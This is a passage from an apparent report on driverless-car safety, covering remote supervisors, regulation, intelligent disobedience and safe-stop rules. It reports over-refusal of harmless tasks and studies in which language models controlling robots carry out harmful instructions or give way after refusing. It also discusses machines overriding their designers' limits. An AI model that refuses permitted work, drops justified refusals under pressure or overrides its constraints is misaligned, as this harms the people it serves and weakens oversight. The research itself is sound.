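All of this applies only "provided it is safe to do so", and the operator "shall not drive". The definition doesn't specify who judges whether an action is safe, but the automated driving system must still perform the whole driving task, which by definition includes detecting and responding to objects. A car that drove into a child because a supervisor had confirmed the manoeuvre would not be performing that task. The EU text therefore leads to much the same result as Germany's no. 5, but less directly.

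Tesla's direct control at up to 10 mph would not fit these definitions, because the person would be driving. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) revised the rules in March, mainly for automated valet parking, but did not change the provisions on remote operators. An EU approval can replace the German operating permit, but the car must still meet section 1e(2) to drive in Germany without a driver.

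The UN's new rules on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185, are vaguer and not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the text on 30 July, and it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. According to a summary of UNECE's *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a proposal for the regulation's second version, the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination".

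The proposal asks regulators to distinguish remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote intervention, and to state which of them the regulation covers. Without definitions, one country's approval authority could treat a proposed path as advice while another treated it as driving. Termination was probably the easiest function to agree on, since nearly everyone accepts that someone outside the car should be able to end its journey. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. Waymo had its programme audited in 2025 against a voluntary industry guide.

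### A child in front of a bus

Suppose a driverless car in a German town stops behind a bus blocking its lane. To pass, it would have to cross a solid line, so it needs an approval under nos. 3 and 4.

1. The car sends its camera pictures and a proposed path around the bus.
2. The supervisor sees that the opposite lane is empty. The bus hides the road in front of it, but the supervisor approves the path after five seconds.
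3. During those five seconds, a child steps off the pavement in front of the bus and starts to cross.
4. Before moving off, the software tests the path against its current readings.

If a sensor detects the child, perhaps through the windows of the bus, the car must stay where it is. It is already in a minimal risk condition, so refusing only causes a delay. The supervisor should get a message that the car has rejected the path, and should have no button that forces it to go.

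The harder case is a child whom the car's sensors can't detect either. The path then passes the check although it is dangerous, and everything depends on how the car drives it. Suppose the child comes into view when the car is 3 metres away from her path. If the car takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², its stopping distance at speed *v* is

0.3*v* + *v*²/12

| Speed past the bus | Distance needed to stop | Result |
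|---|---|---|
| 7 km/h | 0.9 m | Stops well short |
| 16 km/h | 3.0 m | Only just stops |
| 30 km/h | 8.3 m | Reaches her path at nearly 29 km/h |

So the software has to treat the hidden space as if someone might be in it, and pass at about walking pace. German traffic rules already require that speed when passing a bus standing at a stop with its hazard lights on. The supervisor also made a mistake. The pictures did not show the road in front of the bus, so they were arguably not good enough to judge the situation, as section 1f(2) requires.

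A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows that this limit is real, although no remote supervisor was involved until afterwards. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, a pupil got out of a car near a school and crossed quickly between stopped vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit her, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a supervisor in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

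### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to wait. The car's software sent a remote supervisor the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The supervisor answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

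Markey's office thinks the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the supervisor had an American driving licence. The supervisor was in Novi, Michigan, so this case did not involve the overseas staff whom the office criticises. Waymo had told NHTSA a month earlier that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, after regulators began investigating similar incidents.

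The check may have failed because the supervisor was asked for a fact rather than a proposed path. The software can test a proposed path against its sensors, but here it apparently used the supervisor's answer to resolve its own uncertainty. A test for obstacles would not have helped if the lane ahead was clear, since drivers have to wait for a school bus in case a child runs out. For the same reason, Germany's no. 5 might not have caught the error, and the car would have needed to apply the traffic rule itself.

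A made-up example shows how much a single answer should count. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90 per cent, and supervisors answer such questions correctly 99 times in 100. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 8.3 per cent

A car that drove on after one "No" would be passing an active school bus about one time in twelve, even with a very reliable supervisor. Requiring a second person to say "No" would reduce the risk to below 0.1 per cent if the two people's errors were independent, but people looking at the same unclear video tend to make the same mistake. It would probably be better to accept "Yes, wait" from one person and to require the sensors to agree before acting on "No, go". Cars would then wait behind some buses for longer than necessary.

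### Forged commands

Companies work hard to verify that instructions come from their own staff. Waymo and Tesla require supervisors to log in with a hardware device and other credentials. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, requires both ends of the connection to prove their identity with digital certificates and blocks expired or unauthorised commands, according to Nicole DuPuis's reply to Markey.

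This kind of authentication shows that a message came from someone with the right credentials and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the road is clear. In the bus example, the approval is genuine even though the child is still there. An expiry time stops an attacker from replaying yesterday's approval, but an approval five seconds old can be just as wrong. Like the headlight rule described earlier, the onboard check works no matter who sent the command, even if it was a thief using a supervisor's account.

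The onboard check can't replace authentication. An attacker could take a passenger somewhere she does not want to go by sending the car a series of individually safe instructions, such as a new destination followed by ordinary turns. The check would not block any of them, because none would put anyone in danger on the road.

Forged orders to stop are the hardest to handle, because of the asymmetry described above. The car stops under no. 8 if it accepts the forgery, and under no. 10 if it detects it. An attacker who only wants to block traffic therefore succeeds either way, and could get the same result by jamming the radio link. One car stopped at the roadside does little harm, but hundreds stopping at once could hold up ambulances across a city.

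Operators can limit how far an attack spreads. Tesla's supervisors can connect only to cars that need help and that internal software has assigned to them, so a stolen account should not give access to the whole fleet. That limit is harder to apply to the stop command in Germany, where a supervisor must be able to deactivate a car at any time. An operator could still require a second person to confirm any order that stops many cars at once, while letting each supervisor stop a single car immediately.

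## Software that judges whether an instruction would cause harm

The check on a remote supervisor's instruction looks for danger on the road ahead, but some instructions pass it and still end badly. For example, a passenger might tell a driverless taxi, "Drive to the market square." The request is harmless on most days, when cars may cross the square, but on Saturdays the square is full of stalls and shoppers. A safety filter would let the taxi enter at walking pace, because the taxi could always stop before touching anyone. A geofence would keep it out only if someone had marked the market on the map. Although no single movement would be dangerous, the taxi would end up stuck in a crowd, perhaps blocking an ambulance.

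Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, tested a household version of the problem. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, controlled a small robot arm and was told to put a knife in a toy basket, unlabelled vitamins in a children's snack bowl, or chocolate on a cat's platter. The control software's safety limits only restrained movements that were too fast or out of bounds, so they would not stop the arm from slowly placing a knife within a child's reach. The model attempted the task in all 15 trials and completed four. The other 11 failed because the arm was clumsy.

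To catch such commands, software has to work out what an instruction would lead to, and sometimes what the person wants.

### Five conditions for accepting an instruction

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts an instruction. Here they are for the taxi on a Saturday:

| Condition | Question for the taxi | Answer |
|---|---|---|
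| Knowledge | Does it have a route to the square? | Yes |
| Capacity | Can it physically get there? | Yes, slowly |
| Priority and timing | Is it free to go now? | Yes |
| Social role | May this person choose the destination? | Yes, she is the passenger |
| Permissibility | Would going there break a principle, such as not harming people? | Possibly |

Most earlier robots turned down requests only for lack of knowledge or ability. To cover the last two conditions, Briggs and Scheutz wrote a rule in formal logic:

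obligated to do X, and not permitted to refrain from X ⇒ adopt X as a goal

The robot's obligation to follow an instruction comes from the role of the person giving it. The robot may refrain if the instructed action is unsafe, meaning that it could possibly harm anyone. That definition is too broad for a vehicle, because any car journey could possibly harm someone, and a taxi that applied it literally would refuse every trip. A version for the road would need a threshold for how likely and how serious the harm must be.

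The rule was demonstrated on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing at the edge of a raised surface. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no support ahead and it declined. It declined a second time because walking forward was unsafe. Then the person promised to catch it, and it walked forward at the next request. The safety rule allowed for exceptions, but the published procedure does not check whether the person can keep such a promise. If the taxi accepted "the stallholders will move" in the same way, anyone could persuade it to drive into the crowd.

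Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) later studied how a robot should phrase a refusal, as well as when it should refuse.

### Intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs learn to ignore a command to cross the road when a car is coming. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that machines working with people need the same ability, and that they should consider the whole plan behind a command. For example, if a user asks a guide robot to take a turn that is safe but leads to a crossing the user cannot manage, the robot should suggest another route before the turn.

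The process has five steps, which for the taxi might go like this:

1. **Global objectives.** The taxi has a standing goal of keeping its passenger and everyone nearby safe.
2. **Local objectives.** The passenger wants to go to the market square.
3. **Plan recognition.** She has mentioned a café on the far side, so she probably expects the taxi to cross the square and stop at the door.
4. **Consistency check.** That plan would take the taxi through a crowd, which conflicts with the standing goal.
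5. **Mediation.** The taxi offers to stop at the nearest corner. If she insists on the door, it refuses to enter the square.

If the taxi runs these steps at the start of the journey, it has more options than it would at the edge of the square, where it could do little but stop. Plan recognition is the weakest step because the software must infer a whole plan from a few words. For example, it might wrongly refuse a stallholder who has a permit to unload.

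Mirsky also adapts the levels of driving automation into a scale from 0 to 5, which measures how far a machine acts independently of the people it works with. Each level has its own kind of disobedience.

| Level | What disobedience means | The taxi on a Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Only an appearance of it, after a misreading | Goes to Market Street by mistake |
| 1, support | Proposing a correction that the person may reject | Warns about the market and suggests the corner |
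| 2, occasional autonomy | Ignoring an instruction | Does not turn into the square |
| 3, limited autonomy | Taking control from a person for a time | Stops someone who is driving it by hand from turning in |
| 4, full autonomy under constraints | Breaking a constraint on its own behaviour | Leaves its approved area to escape a fire |
| 5, full autonomy | Rejecting its whole mission | Stops carrying passengers |

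The F-16's automatic pull-up is at about level 3. At levels 4 and 5, the machine overrides its designers' limits rather than just declining a passenger's request. Mirsky's example for level 4 is a car that breaks the speed limit because a passenger has a medical crisis. That may sometimes be right, but a limit is no longer hard if the software can decide to override it. Mirsky notes that disobedience at these levels is uncommon in current systems and wants human designers to keep ultimate control. People might also exploit a machine's ability to disobey by getting it to override its own safeguards.

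### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) describes the guide dog's situation mathematically, as a game between a leader, who proposes a move, and a follower, who obeys or disobeys. In the example, the passenger is the leader and the taxi is the follower. If the taxi disobeys, nothing changes and she can propose something else. The game ends when she reaches her goal (the café) or comes to harm.

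The two players have different information. The passenger can tell which moves reach the café, but she can't distinguish harmful moves from those that are merely unhelpful. The taxi can tell all three kinds apart. With a single move, the payoffs are as follows, the passenger's first and the taxi's second:

| Proposed move | Taxi obeys | Taxi disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the café | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
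| Harmful | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

The taxi does best by refusing harmful moves and obeying all others. The passenger can predict this, so she proposes a move that reaches the café if there is one, which gives her a payoff of 1 and the taxi 0. If there isn't one, she gets 0 whatever she proposes. Hornig and Mirsky point out that the follower, here the taxi, doesn't need to know the goal or be rewarded for reaching it. This is convenient for engineers because it is often easier to recognise harm than to recognise what someone wants.

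But the game is built on the assumptions that a move that reaches the goal is never harmful and that only harm to the leader counts. Saturday's request breaks both, because the passenger wants to be driven to the café door and the danger is to other people. A version for vehicles would need a fourth kind of move, one that reaches the goal but hurts bystanders. The passenger would gain from that move and the taxi should refuse it, a conflict that doesn't normally arise between a guide dog and its handler.

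When the game has several moves, the players can get stuck in a "safety trap", a set of situations in which no move reaches the goal and every harmless move leads to another situation in the set. Suppose stalls close off the entrance to a yard beside the square after the taxi turns into it. The taxi can move around the yard, but every way out goes through the crowd. The passenger can propose only useless or harmful moves, and the taxi can refuse the harmful ones forever, in which case she stays safe but never arrives.

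The scoring makes this worse because the taxi earns a point for each harmful move it refuses and nothing for arriving. It therefore scores highest when it is trapped with a passenger who keeps requesting harmful moves. Hornig and Mirsky reply that the passenger can keep proposing a move that reaches the goal, and the taxi loses a point each time it refuses. They conclude that optimal play always reaches the goal if a safe route exists. Their conclusion seems to require a passenger who can spot traps in advance. If she proposes turning into the yard without realizing it is a trap, the taxi obeys because it would lose a point by refusing and loses nothing by obeying. Giving no points for refusing a harmful move, while keeping the penalties, would remove the reward for being trapped without changing the taxi's best choice in any row.

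Harm can still come later, because real software makes mistakes. If the taxi wrongly obeys one harmful request in 100, the chance that it obeys at least one of 50 such requests is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. The game also leaves out changes in the surroundings, such as the movement of a crowd.

### A planner that finds another way

To mediate, the taxi should also look for another way to do what the passenger wants, not just refuse. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) presents a planner that does this using hierarchical task networks, a method that breaks a task such as "reach the brown square on the map" into smaller tasks until only single moves are left. The designers add directives, which are tests that return true when the vehicle has broken a rule, for example by entering a forbidden zone.

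Before each move, the planner checks whether the vehicle is already breaking a directive and then whether the next move would break one. If the next move would break a directive, the planner picks the permitted move that ends nearest to the destination and plans again from there.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested the planner in a simulation with five drones on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The grid had ten "red zones", each four cells in size, which jumped to new places at random. They compared the planner with drones that ignored the directive and with drones that stopped and waited for a new order. Each figure is an average over 100 runs, and the ranges cover different rates at which the zones jumped.

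| Type of drone | Destinations reached, out of 5 | Red-zone violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the directive | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Stops at a red zone | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |
| Replans | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |

The useful comparison is between stopping and replanning, because it shows how much the operator loses when a drone refuses a command without finding another plan. The drones that ignored the rule did poorly partly because of the scoring. Each drone started with 38 points and lost 20 for every step in a red zone, so two such steps eliminated it.

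The zero violations follow almost directly from the set-up. Red zones never appeared on top of a drone and always had gaps between them, so looking one move ahead was enough. A car in a narrow street may need to look much further ahead, as the taxi in the yard shows. When two directives conflict, the planner picks one arbitrarily, which would be unacceptable if, say, a drone had to enter a forbidden zone to avoid a crash. Replanning also doesn't help when the problem is the destination itself. Some red zones appeared on a drone's destination, and the drone never got there. Similarly, the taxi can drive round a market on the way to the station, but no detour will make it safe to park in the middle of the market.

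### Language models at the controls

People have to write R-HTN's directives, and no list will cover every situation that matters, such as a market, a school fête or a burst water main. Large language models contain a lot of everyday knowledge about them. They can also turn speech into commands for a car, drone or robot arm, so the same software might both judge an instruction and carry it out.

General-purpose models still drive slowly. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four of them steer a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park, with a person's foot over the brake. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt and after nearly five minutes. It typically took 4.9 seconds to decide on a new movement, compared with 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1.

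A different weakness of models trained specifically for driving is that they often ignore the instruction. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested such models twice in the same simulated scene with conflicting instructions, such as "turn left" and "go straight". In 93.2 per cent of the successful runs, the model failed when given the other instruction. In most cases, the first instruction had happened to match the manoeuvre the model preferred.

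This makes their refusals hard to interpret. You et al. also gave seven systems six unsafe requests each, including tailgating and parking in an occupied space. The systems performed the prohibited manoeuvre in 3 of the 42 runs, but only 11 runs counted as safe. SimLingo, for example, never carried out the unsafe request, yet none of its six runs counted as safe. Six requests per system are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and the test included no matching harmless requests to measure false refusals.

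### Refusing in words and refusing in action

General-purpose models often recognise a dangerous instruction when someone asks about it in a chat. Declining the same instruction while controlling a machine is a harder test. The best evidence on this comes from robot arms and may not apply exactly to vehicles.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on five harmful tasks. One was "put the can on the burner", where the can held compressed air. The models refused 73 per cent of the requests in text. They refused 25 per cent when they wrote code for a simulated robot, and 19 per cent when they moved its arms using camera pictures. On a physical robot with the same kind of arm control, six models refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the physical robot.

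The transcripts suggest that models complied with dangerous instructions most often because they misidentified the object. Sometimes a model named the object but didn't predict what would happen. In the 174 physical-robot runs where a model complied with the burner instruction, its output never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability. Occasionally a model recognised both the object and the action and still complied.

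*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested harmless-sounding instructions in dangerous scenes, which is closer to the taxi's problem. In one task, a colleague asks a robot to put everything that must stay cold into the fridge, but one item is a salmonella culture and the fridge is only for reagents. In every task, the model received the clue to the danger separately from the instruction. Alt ran 11 tasks on six models, in settings that ranged from a chat about an imaginary robot to continuous control of a simulated arm. Each task also had a harmless version.

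| Model | Dangerous action, in chat | Dangerous action, controlling the arm | Harmless tasks left undone under continuous control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% | 9–12% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% | 9–12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% | 9–12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11–31% in every setting | 11–31% in every setting | 9–12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10% or less | 10% or less | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10% or less | 10% or less | 28% |

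The three models whose weights anyone can download became far more dangerous once they controlled the arm, but the three commercial models did not. Models flagged the hazard before acting in 73 per cent of the dangerous runs, so failing to notice it was not the main cause. Sun and colleagues found misidentified objects more often, presumably because their models had to recognise everything from camera images, whereas Alt's models also had labels and laboratory records.

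GPT-6 Astra looks careful in Alt's results and careless in Grover's, although both used the same test software, Inspect Robots. This is possibly because Alt's setup let the model speak to the operator and stop at any time, while Grover's instructions allowed it to give up only if the goal could not be achieved. The tasks also differed, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, a vehicle maker could make a model safer just by giving it an explicit way to decline.

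A model also has to keep refusing when an operator insists. In Alt's tests, models that had first refused went on to perform the dangerous action in 10 per cent of cases in chat and 22 per cent under continuous control. They usually gave way at the operator's first reply, which added no information about the hazard. While controlling the arm, Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 dangerous runs, but in 54 more it refused and then complied when the operator insisted. The two GPT models never gave way after refusing.

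### The cost of caution

The GPT models were cautious even with harmless tasks. They left a fifth or more of these undone, often because they stopped to ask where to pour away a harmless liquid. Some tasks went unfinished for other reasons, and 37 per cent of those left undone under continuous control followed a failed movement. When Alt added a safe way to do a dangerous task, the GPT models still declined or asked a question in 84 per cent of runs under continuous control, while Claude Fable 5.2 found the safe way in 53 per cent.

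While Ramabadran and colleagues were developing their driving test, GPT-6 Astra often refused to move the Corolla at all, even in an empty car park, at low speed and with a licensed driver ready to brake. GPT-5.6 Sol drove with the same prompts and tools. The driver later had to brake in 10 of the 11 test attempts, so a general-purpose model may be right to decline to drive a real car, even though these look like false refusals.

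In the voice-command benchmark of Afroze and colleagues, the strongest models rarely refused commands they should have carried out. The two Gemini models refused none of the 41 such commands, and all three of the strongest models recognised all 16 emergencies. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model, wrongly refused only one command but wrongly executed 22 of the 161 that called for a different response. Makers using smaller models may therefore have to choose whether they prefer wrongful refusals or wrongful executions of commands.

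### A fixed checker after the model

The taxi could have a fixed checker between the model and the controls, like the one described earlier for a simulated in-car assistant:

1. The language model turns the passenger's words into a proposal in a set format, such as a destination and a stopping place.
2. The checker compares the proposal with facts that don't depend on the conversation, such as today's road closures and the number of people the cameras can see.
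3. If the proposal passes, the driving software plans the route, and a safety filter tests each movement.
4. If it fails, the checker returns the reason and the model proposes something else, such as the corner.

The drone server described earlier, which rejected a target outside its permitted area, is a simple checker of this kind. Alt suggests one that compares each robot command with the laboratory's records. *Vision and Language* (2026) recommends treating a passenger's words as a soft constraint, subject to the traffic rules, and checking again as the scene changes. Passengers use vague phrases like "right here", and speech software mishears them, so without these safeguards a small change in wording could change the car's path.

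Grover's remedy needs neither the list of hazards that a fixed checker relies on nor a second model. Before the first movement, the software gives the model the camera pictures and a prompt asking whether it would carry out the instruction. GPT-6 Astra, which had earlier attempted every hazardous task, answered no to all 15 of them and yes to all 15 harmless ones. However, Grover ran the check on recorded pictures, and the wording of each hazardous instruction revealed the hazard. With so few trials, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 20 per cent. A sensible design would probably use the prompt to judge the goal and a fixed checker to test every command.

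### What a checker cannot know about intent

Whether a trip is innocent can depend on why someone wants it. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) kept a robot's task the same and changed only the stated reason. One request, for example, was to put cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. Their main robot model, which can output only movements and so has no way to refuse, completed the task about 95 per cent of the time whatever the reason. Three text-screening programs flagged 92 to 98 per cent of the requests that stated the harm outright, but at most 6 per cent of those that only implied it. Human readers recognised the harmful intent in 82 per cent of these implied cases.

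When Karne and Balaji made the screening stricter, so that the programs flagged 1 to 3 per cent of harmless robot instructions, 50 to 90 per cent of the implied-harm runs still got through. Suppose one taxi trip in a million has a harmful purpose and the passenger hints at it. A program with those error rates would stop at least 10,000 harmless trips in every million and have at best an even chance of stopping the harmful one.

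Karne and Balaji think checkers may need to reason about what an act will do instead of how the request is worded. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) describes a driving system that takes a similar approach. The part that chooses the manoeuvre receives both the passenger's command and a prediction of the manoeuvre's consequences. This suits the market square case because the crowd is in danger whatever the passenger's reason for going there.

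Such a prediction does not cover harm that happens after the journey. A passenger who takes a taxi to someone's home to attack them gives an ordinary instruction, and the drive itself is safe. Unless the passenger mentions the purpose, the software cannot detect it from the instruction or the road. A human taxi driver could not tell either, and few passengers would want a car that questioned them about every trip.

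## Stopping as a safe mode for driverless cars

When a driverless car refuses an instruction, or can't continue for some other reason, it usually stops. The stopped state is the minimal risk condition that German law requires, and engineers call the driving that leads to it a minimal risk manoeuvre. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but for a car, stopping is often the obvious choice. However, the car can block an ambulance if it stops in the wrong place, or hurt someone while moving to a better one.

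### From the trigger to the restart

The European Commission's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles cover the whole sequence:

1. Something makes the car give up the trip. It may have a fault, reach a limit that its maker set, such as heavy snow or the edge of its area, or be in a collision. A passenger or a remote supervisor can also ask it to stop.
2. The car looks for "the safest possible place", given the traffic and the layout of the road.
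3. It signals what it is about to do to its passengers and to other road users, for example with its hazard lights.
4. It slows to a standstill, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure it may brake harder.
5. It stays there until its own checks, a supervisor or both confirm that the cause has gone.

At 4 m/s², a car needs 24 metres and 3.5 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, and 96 metres and 7 seconds from 100 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s² would halve these distances and times, but would give the driver behind less time to react. The 4 m/s² figure applies to safe-mode stops, but if a child runs out, the car may brake as hard as it can. Vehicles that carry standing passengers normally have to stay within 2.4 m/s², so a driverless bus would need about 40 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

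Passengers must have a way to request a stop. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock once it is safe, and people must be able to get out of the stationary vehicle. The passenger doesn't choose where the vehicle stops, which is sensible because someone who panics in a motorway tunnel should not be able to park there. But stopping is a poor response to some emergencies, such as a heart attack, when the passenger needs to get to a hospital. In September 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco stayed still because two men were standing in front of it, pestering the woman inside for her phone number.

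Under the restart rule, the car's own checks can be enough for it to restart, which suits a brief fault such as a camera cutting out for a second. The European Commission's 2026 rules for automated valet parking go further. If a car only seems to have left its permitted area because of a brief position error, it may carry on as soon as it has confirmed that it is still inside. Without such a rule, a car might keep stopping on the ramps of a multi-storey car park, where satellite signals are poor.

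### Where to stop

*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors*, an industry paper from 2019, divides stops by whether the car can still drive well enough to leave the traffic lane and park ("park vehicle") or not ("stop-in-path"). The international standard from ISO (2024) similarly separates stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder. It also distinguishes an in-lane stop from a straight stop, which is presumably for a car that can brake but can no longer follow a bend.

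| Where the car stops | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | Brakes | Leaving the lane on a bend |
| In its lane | Brakes, steering and lane detection | A driver behind who notices too late |
| On the shoulder | Also the sensors that cover the next lane | Hitting someone while changing lanes |
| At an exit or in a car park | Nearly everything, for several minutes | The fault getting worse on the way |

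A safer stopping place usually takes longer to reach, and the car has to drive there with its fault. Suppose the next exit is 2 km away, which is two minutes at 60 km/h, and a recovery crew would take 20 minutes to reach a car stopped in its lane. Driving on is then safer unless a minute of impaired driving is more than ten times as dangerous as a minute of standing in the lane. A car could probably manage two minutes after losing one of several cameras, but not after losing all of them. The safer choice also depends on the road, since standing in the fast lane of a motorway at night is far more dangerous than standing in a 30 km/h street.

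Under China's mandatory national standard, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, a Level 3 car whose driver does not take over must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The standard applies to new models from July 2027 and to all models a year later.

### Can a live lane count as minimal risk?

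SAE's definitions let the minimal risk condition vary with the type of failure and the circumstances. In an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out that if the condition means whatever state the automated driving system can reach, every system reaches it. A system that can only stop in its own lane would satisfy the definition each time it did so. It would therefore count as Level 4, and there would no longer be a Level 3, where a person has to take over because the system can't always reach safety.

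He proposes two terms. The "attainable" condition is the best state the car can reach, given the limits of the ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The "expected" condition is the state it should reach given only the vehicle and the surroundings. If the two differ, the ADS has failed.

| What happens | Attainable | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
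| A blizzard or a crash makes a narrow road impassable | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| The car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find a clear path to the shoulder | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder |

So a live lane can count as minimal risk only when a fully working ADS would have been stuck there too. The car that hit the deer should still stop in its lane, because that is the best it can do. Smith does not think the failure necessarily makes the system bad, though he suspects that in many such cases the maker has provided too little backup. His test also stops a maker from lowering the standard by leaving parts out. If a car has no backup power supply and stalls when the main supply fails, the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder.

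Smith concedes that the test has a drawback, because someone has to decide where the ADS ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator that an ordinary car would also have could count as part of either. The boundary matters when a part breaks, but the most common complaint about driverless taxis is that they stop because the software can't determine what to do. The vehicle is then sound and the road is passable, so by Smith's test the stop is a failure of the ADS.

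### What the UN rules leave open

UN Regulation No. 185 will not settle the question soon. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said it was expected to enter into force about a month later. But as described earlier, countries have until the end of January 2027 to object, so it is not yet in force.

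The regulation uses "mitigated risk condition" instead of "minimal risk condition", a more modest and probably more accurate term. It distinguishes systems that rely on a person to take over from systems that don't. If that person is missing or doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company. A proposal summarised in SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) corrects a draft that would have held the two kinds to different standards, so that both must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules once they leave the conditions they were built for.

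The rules don't specify how a vehicle must reach that state or where it must stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance that the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and perhaps hazard lights. Its examples of stopping places include the vehicle's lane, the shoulder, a road off the highway and the nearest parking space. Some freedom is reasonable, since no regulator can list every road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation also forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic, and the UK has proposed clarifying that ordinary manoeuvres such as waiting to turn don't count.

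The reporting rules have a more worrying gap. Makers must report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that they need not report when the vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, a term the regulation doesn't define, or when it gets into a conflict with other traffic on the way. A car that stopped across the doors of a fire station might therefore never appear in the figures for failed stops. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in September 2026 the UK still listed as open questions how to define the condition, how to assess its risks and what the vehicle must do afterwards.

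### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

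Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. Exponent concluded that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to clear the lane. The software had also lost track of the woman, although her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras. The car stopped for good only when a rear wheel slipped and the software treated this as a fault. Exponent believed that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

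In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Philip Koopman, the driverless-car safety expert quoted in earlier sections, and William Widen, a law professor, write that the company tried to portray the crash as an unforeseeable freak event. They call it highly problematic to move a vehicle without first locating a pedestrian it has just struck. Their criticism seems fair. The first collision was unusual, but designers could have foreseen that a pedestrian might end up under a car.

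Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would stay still after a similar crash. By then California had suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, partly because officials said the company had not shown them the footage of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

The car injured the woman further while carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre. It was pulling over to the side of the road, which usually ranks as safer than stopping in the lane. The EU rules might not have prevented this. They require a car to aim to stop after an accident and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it may not resume "normal operation" until its own checks or a supervisor have confirmed that it is in a safe state. But pulling over is arguably part of the manoeuvre and so needs no such confirmation. Even if it did, the car's own checks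 would have had to cover the space under the car to prevent the further injury.

A simple interlock might have worked better. After any collision with a person, or with something the software cannot identify, the car would stay still until a human had looked at the camera pictures. This would usually block a lane for a minute or two. Some cases would have to be exempt, such as a car that a collision has pushed onto a railway line. Draft UN guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, covers cases where a driverless vehicle may need to move before anyone can verify the state of its driving system, and lets a police officer or firefighter drive it by hand. Here, "need" should mean that someone's life is in danger, not just that traffic is queuing.

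### Blocked emergency crews

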